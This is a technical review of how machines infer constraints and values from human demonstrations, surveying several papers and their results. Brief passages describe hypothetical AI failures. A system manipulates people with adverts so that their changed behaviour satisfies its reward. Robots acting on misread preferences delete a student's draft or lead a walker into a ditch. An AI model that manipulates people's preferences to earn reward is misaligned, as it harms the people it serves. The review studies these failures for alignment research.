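Here Rᵢ is the average reward per step of demonstration i. When m is 0, two equally good demonstrations each have an even chance of being preferred. When m is 3, demonstration i has an even chance only if βRᵢ is 3 higher than βRⱼ, so the learned rewards have to be further apart to fit the person's ranking. The person says roughly how the gaps between groups compare, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The researchers then try different margins until the gaps in the learned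 rewards match that proportion.

The ranking method accurately inferred how far two simulated robots were allowed to run, using 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations of each. The limits were 8 for Half-Cheetah and 10 for Ant, and the typical errors were about 0.3 and 0.4. The average-cost method of Gaurav and colleagues missed by about 8 and 10 because it placed the limits close to where the robots started. It also took almost six hours on Half-Cheetah, compared with 55 minutes for the ranking method.

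This comparison is weak evidence about which method infers constraints better, because the methods received different data. Gaurav and colleagues' method had 200 good demonstrations, some of which broke the constraint, and no examples labelled as bad. Inferring a constraint is much easier when the runs that broke it are labelled than when the method has to infer it from runs that mostly obeyed it.

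Papadimitriou and Brown still assume that the observer knows the nominal reward, and they also need a reliable judge to rank the demonstrations. All their demonstrations came from trained policies, and in at least one test they chose the margins that best matched the gaps under the true reward, so they haven't shown how well the method works with a person's rough or inconsistent rankings. Somebody also has to produce the bad demonstrations, which can be done safely in a simulator but not in a hospital. The method learns a penalty for each violation, so a robot that uses these penalties will still break a rule when the gain is large enough.

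### Keeping several constraints in play

An observer who can't be sure of the constraint can use Bayesian constraint inference, which gives each possible constraint a probability instead of choosing the one that fits best. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown developed this approach before the ranking method. Papadimitriou and Brown note that it also lets a learner choose which demonstrations to ask for.

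Suppose the walker's observer starts by giving A and C each an independent 5 per cent chance of being off limits. After ten walks along B, with β at 1, the observer is almost certain that A is off limits. The probability for C has risen to only about 16 per cent, because the walker might have used C by now if it were open. Choosing the constraint with the highest likelihood would have forbidden both. A robot with the probabilities could stay on B while it was open and try C if B flooded.

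The probabilities depend on everything the observer assumed. If the walker doesn't know about A, the observer will be almost certain of a rule that doesn't exist. A Bayesian observer could include ignorance and inability among the possible explanations, but would then need a prior probability for each, and the walks along B wouldn't change the relative odds of these explanations.

In confidence-aware constraint inference, which Subramanian and colleagues introduced in 2024, the user sets a confidence level, and the method looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. In the walker's case, an observer who wanted to be 95 per cent sure would have to forbid C as well as A, because a constraint on A alone has only an 84 per cent probability of being strict enough. This guards against missing a rule but produces more false prohibitions. The guarantee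 also assumes a correct model of the demonstrator, so a careless walker could make the observer confident in a constraint that is too weak.

CoCoRL only mixes behaviour known to be safe, so it needs demonstrators who are safe but not necessarily skilled. A walker who wanders aimlessly without touching the flowerbed is as useful to it as one who takes the best permitted route, because the method doesn't depend on explaining why a walker passed up a shorter route.

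### Demonstrations by people

Demonstrations from trained agents can't test most of these assumptions, because the agents usually pursue exactly the reward that the researchers gave them and know every option in the simulator. Human demonstrations can test them, but few studies have used any. Scobee and Sastry's sixteen volunteers had a fixed goal and a simple task, and walked around an obstacle that everyone could see, so the assumptions were unusually likely to hold.

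Gaurav and colleagues applied their method to recordings of motorway traffic in Germany to learn which combinations of speed and distance from the car ahead are unacceptable. The other two methods assigned high penalties to more of the situations the drivers had actually been in, which suggests that their constraints were too strict. But no one knows the true constraint, and a method that forbade nothing would have passed this test perfectly. Some of the drivers may also have been following too closely, and if so, the constraint should not permit everything they did.

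In February 2026, Papadopoulos and Vouros published a larger test with their SafeQIL method, which treats unfamiliar states as potentially unsafe and doesn't infer an explicit constraint. They recorded people steering simulated vehicles with a keyboard, 40 times on each of four tasks, because they knew of no public human demonstrations for these tasks. The vehicles had to reach a goal among obstacles, circle within a boundary, press buttons or push an object.

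The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost in brackets, over three training runs. The variational method is the one from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues:

| Task | People | No constraint | Variational method | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 (0) | 27.5 (49) | 21.9 (63) | 5.3 (34) |
| Circle | 24.3 (0) | 58.8 (392) | 26.3 (5) | 27.1 (29) |
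| Press buttons | 14.1 (0) | 19.5 (299) | −14.1 (35) | −3.8 (70) |
| Push an object | 7.5 (0) | 1.5 (245) | −9.1 (56) | −0.6 (57) |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on every task, by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the agent that had no constraint. But it earned less reward than the people on three of the four tasks, and none of the learned policies matched the people's perfect safety record. On the first task, the variational method did worse on safety than the agent with no constraint. The results also varied widely between runs. On the button task, for example, SafeQIL's safety cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73.

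The demonstrators never broke a constraint, so the test didn't cover careless ones. SafeQIL would treat a demonstrated violation as familiar and therefore safe. Clumsy demonstrations are less likely to mislead it in the usual way, because it doesn't infer a constraint from each better option that a demonstrator missed. But they may still keep the learner from looking for anything better, because they limit the value it gives to unfamiliar steps.

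The goal task also shows how hard it is to check whether a person is skilled enough. People earned 11.4 on it without touching an obstacle, while the unconstrained agent earned 27.5 and hit many. An observer who assumes the people were experts must attribute the whole difference to the constraints, although some of it may come from steering with a keyboard.

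## What value learning assumes about the demonstrator, and how the two compare

An observer who infers constraints usually knows what the demonstrator wants. In value learning, the observer is trying to find that out, so they can't judge a choice by the reward it earned. If the walker takes the path (B) on ten days, the observer can infer what the walker wants only by assuming something about how the walker chooses.

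Value learning usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, as in the Boltzmann model. But many human errors are systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long their work will take, and an observer who knew this would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead thought the student cared too much about short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

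### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour can't reveal both how people choose and what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for the reward, while a human planner includes all of a person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

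A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if together they produce the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is part of some compatible pair, because for any reward one can choose a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy.

Suppose the walker minds crossing the flowerbed as much as three units of walking. They take B on ordinary days and cut across the flowerbed, A, when B floods. At least four pairs explain this:

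| What the walker wants | How the walker chooses | Ordinary day | B floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short walks, no trampling | Takes the best route | B | A |
| Long walks, trampling | Takes the worst route | B | A |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | B | A |
| To do whatever they in fact do | Takes the most rewarding step | B | A |

The pairs also make the same predictions about every other errand, so seeing the walker in new surroundings, which helped with shaped rewards, doesn't help here. But the choice between the pairs matters for a robot meant to serve the walker. If the robot adopts the reward in the second row and pursues it competently, it will lead the walker along C, the worst route for a walker who wants what the first row describes.

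Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a robot could do if it infers a reward from behaviour alone. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the robot follows, behaviour alone can't rule out a reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

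Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both.

Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Adding one short instruction to a program for any compatible pair turns it into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the pair in the third row, a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it, needs only the policy and a few extra lines, as does the pair in the fourth row. These contrived explanations are therefore close to the simplest that exist.

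Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reasonable planner and reward from the reversed pair, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses what they want least. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

This argument depends on using a programming language in which operations like changing a sign are short. One could also object that small differences in length matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs took ten bits, the mirror image would start out about a thousand times less likely. But the choice of language determines which version is shorter. For the walker, "choose the lowest total of length plus 3 per crossing" needs no minus signs, although it describes someone who wants long walks and trampling and always fails to get them. Later behaviour could not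 correct a bad ratio of starting probabilities, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that reasonable explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the contrived ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so an explanation that fits one person's judgement contains information that isn't in the behaviour. This remains a conjecture partly because nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable", but the argument about mirror images doesn't depend on it.

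### Evidence and assumptions from elsewhere

People regularly infer what others want and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people usually do fairly well by their own standards, which rules out the walker who always takes the worst route. Constraint inference makes a much stronger normative assumption when it takes the whole reward as known.

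Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently, as if he had them. Alice calls, staying in until the players show their cards. She may be calling because she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she is ahead, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confidence that he is ahead. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards for the same action.

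If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. With a human brain, one would first have to find out which activity represents it.

Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour. An observer who takes it at face value assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants, which seems sensible in most cases.

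### Learning how people choose

Shah and colleagues tested how well a machine can learn a person's planner if it starts with a few assumptions. They mainly assume that the person plans the same way on similar tasks. One version of their method also assumes that the machine knows the reward for some tasks, so it can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards on other tasks. The other version assumes that the planner is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

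They tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with 8,000 demonstrations from each of twelve simulated demonstrators. Six chose consistently. One of these was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation in one of two ways. The other six were the same but with random noise in their choices. The score is the reward a robot earns by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could have earned:

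| Method | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality, exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Assume optimality, neural planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume Boltzmann noise, neural planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner can help, but that the accuracy lost by using a neural network to imitate planning outweighs the gain. That is true for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the planner learned from known rewards scored 87. But in their results for all twelve demonstrators, the learned planner did better overall, because the exact planner scored below 10 per cent on two of the noisy ones. An exact planner is better only if its assumptions about the person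 are roughly right.

They also tried the second version without starting it near optimal, and its score fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version correctly predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal, so choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one. The failed version had learned to predict behaviour well while learning almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

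All of these demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias on every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different situations.

### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors each standard model tolerates. The assumption that people are perfectly optimal tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β, which only rescales the inferred reward. If the observer needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

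No standard model of the demonstrator tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions. That result counts any error in the inferred reward as a failure, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error. On their scale, 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

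Potential shaping explains why. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when watching someone who can be indoors or in a garden. The observer could add 90 to the inferred reward for going out, −10 for each further step in the garden, and −100 for going back in, without changing how well the reward fits what the person does. For someone who goes out and stays out, the discounted total of these additions is 0 at a discount factor of 0.9, about −11 at 0.91, and about 9 at 0.89. The observer could also make each addition a thousand times larger, so that they outweighed everything the person cares about. If the person's true discount factor were 0.91, a robot that planned with it would then keep them indoors whatever they wanted.

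Wrong beliefs about the effects of actions cause similar problems. If an observer thinks a jump fails 10 per cent of the time, adding 9 to the reward for failing and subtracting 1 from the reward for landing appears to leave the expected reward for jumping unchanged. If the jump really fails 20 per cent of the time, the same change raises that expected reward by 1.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. Suppose someone with β at 1 prefers tea to coffee by 0.001. They choose tea 50.025 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975 per cent of the time, so a tiny error in the estimate would reverse the inferred preference. That mistake would matter little, because neither person cares much. The problem is more serious with a strong dislike. A walker who minds crossing the flowerbed by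 20 units and one who minds it by 200 both cross less than once in a million ordinary walks, but only the first would cross to save 100 units.

These theorems describe errors that an observer can't rule out, but those errors may be unlikely. Skalse and Abate note that an observer could avoid some of them by considering fewer possible rewards, as long as the true reward is still included. An observer who assumes the person's reward depends only on a few sensible features would probably never add the strange garden payments.

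Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any finite set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. They construct this demonstrator by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the demonstrated actions, a mismatch that is unlikely to arise by accident.

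They then prove a limit on the error under two assumptions. The true reward must be the only one that best explains the behaviour. The probability of each action must also be strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters, which means roughly that its logarithm has a single peak as the parameters change, and curves downwards by at least some amount k everywhere. The limit is:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

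The error therefore shrinks as the model improves. Another bound limits the divergence when the observer has the wrong discount factor, but it is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. By comparison, the divergence between always taking one of four actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.4.

Hong and colleagues tested this on people by having ten volunteers steer a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The volunteers tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the volunteers and used it as the true demonstrator. They then tried to infer the pad's position, starting with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually making it more like the volunteers. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved,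 and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the position.

The two sets of results are compatible because they allow the observer different ranges of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, so potential shaping could not introduce a second explanation of the behavior, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward. An observer who wants to learn everything a person values is closer to the second case, so Hong and colleagues' reassuring results may not apply.

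### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most models also assume that a demonstrator's way of choosing doesn't change. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning how to earn reward on a small grid. The observer started by giving each of 25 possible rewards a probability of 4 per cent. When it treated a learner as someone who already knew the task, the probability of the true reward was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. That probability rose much further when the observer modelled the learning, even if some of the details were wrong. With one kind of learner, it reached at least 20 per cent across a wide range of incorrect settings.

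Someone who is still learning can even reveal more about their preferences than a practised demonstrator. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows the odds has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. Giles and Chan's learner doesn't know the odds, so after getting an apple, they tend to press the same button again if they like apples and switch if they like bananas. But an observer can infer the preference from these choices only if they know the person is still learning.

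The machine observing people's behaviour can also change it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they love the product. The buyers may now want the product and be acting rationally, or they may want what they always did and the adverts have interfered with their judgement. The purchases fit both explanations, so a system that is rewarded for satisfying people's wishes could gain by changing their behaviour instead.

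### When a limit looks like a preference

An observer can have the right model of how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options they considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

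The same thing happens if the walker takes B because a ditch blocks A. A value learner that overlooks the ditch has to explain the longer route some other way, and may infer a dislike of trampling flowers equal to three units of walking. If the walker later carries the heavy suitcase, the robot will calculate that avoiding the flowers is no longer worth the detour and lead the walker to a ditch they can't cross, no matter how much they want to avoid the detour. The robot might also leave flowers out of the walker's own garden, because it would expect the dislike to reflect something more general about the person.

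Constraint inference would also misinterpret the ditch by treating A as forbidden. But the resulting robot would stay on B with the suitcase, which is right in this case.

The mistake can also reverse what the observer believes. Suppose that length is the only thing the observer thinks the walker might care about, and that the walker can really choose only between B and C:

| Routes the observer thinks were available | What ten walks along B suggest |
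|---|---|
| B and C (correct) | The walker likes short walks |
| A, B and C | The walker doesn't care about length |
| A and B | The walker likes long walks |

In the last case, the observer thinks the walker always took the longer of two routes, when the walker took the shorter. A robot with this reward would lead the walker along C. An observer who already knew that the walker wanted a short route could not make this error, and would conclude only that A was off limits.

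Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids containing lava. For each type of mistake, they compared a robot that had the wrong set of options with one that had the right set, in 24 randomly generated cases. Here regret is how much less reward the first robot earned, so a negative number means that the mistake happened to help. The "best option" is the best of all those that the person had or the robot imagined:

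| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's mistake about the options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some that the person had | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some that the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added some that the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so most mistakes did little harm. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person picked the best of a few bad options, but it was the worst of the options the robot assumed the person had, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The walker who seems to like long walks is an example of this type.

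The first two averages are exact opposites because, if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. When both arrangements are equally likely, the effects average to zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards including too many options. The walker example supports this, since adding C to the observer's list turned a reversed preference into mere indifference. But including A was still a mistake, because the walker couldn't take it. The random cases don't show how often real people's limits lead to the worst kind of error. In a separate test of a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a safer route that stopped elsewhere, and its regret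 was 0.67.

### Allowing constraints in value learning

If overlooking a limit leads the observer to infer a false preference, one might have the observer infer rewards and constraints together. The observer could then record the ditch as a limit, but the behaviour would also become more ambiguous. The following argument for this added ambiguity does not appear in the papers discussed above, but it only slightly extends the remark by Liu and colleagues that many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations.

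If a demonstrator's behaviour is deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same state, and every other action is forbidden, then that behaviour is optimal under any reward because no other policy is available. If A and C are off limits, a walker who always takes B might want short walks, long walks or trampled flowers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on doubt about whether the demonstrator is rational. In this argument, every reward fits even a demonstrator known to be perfectly rational, because constraints that forbid everything but B have the same effect as a planner that ignores the reward.

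More tasks can reduce this ambiguity if the same constraints apply to all of them. Suppose B floods and the walker takes C. The observer then knows that C is allowed, so on the other days the walker must have preferred B to C. A perfectly rational walker who liked long walks would have taken C every time. But A could still be forbidden, so the observer has learned nothing about how the walker feels about flowers. And if the observer doesn't know whether the walker is rational, the hypothesis that the walker always takes the worst route fits the observations as well as before.

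Variation in the demonstrator's behaviour also helps, because a walker who takes B on some ordinary days and C on others shows that both are allowed.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares value learning from demonstrations with the usual form of constraint inference, in which the observer knows the reward:

| | Constraint inference | Value learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows beforehand | The reward, the available options and what each action does | How the demonstrator chooses, the available options and what each action does |
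| Skill the demonstrator needs | Enough to take a better option whenever one is allowed | Any level, if the observer's model describes their mistakes correctly |
| How the observer treats mistakes | A missed gain suggests a rule, and a violation suggests that there is no rule | Random slips count as noise, but repeated mistakes look like preferences |
| What an option not taken means | It is off limits, if it would have earned more | The demonstrator probably values it less |
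| Typical error | A prohibition that doesn't exist | A limit or a bias mistaken for something the person wants |
| What should transfer to new situations | Rules, but not the demonstrator's physical limits | What the person wants, but not their mistakes |
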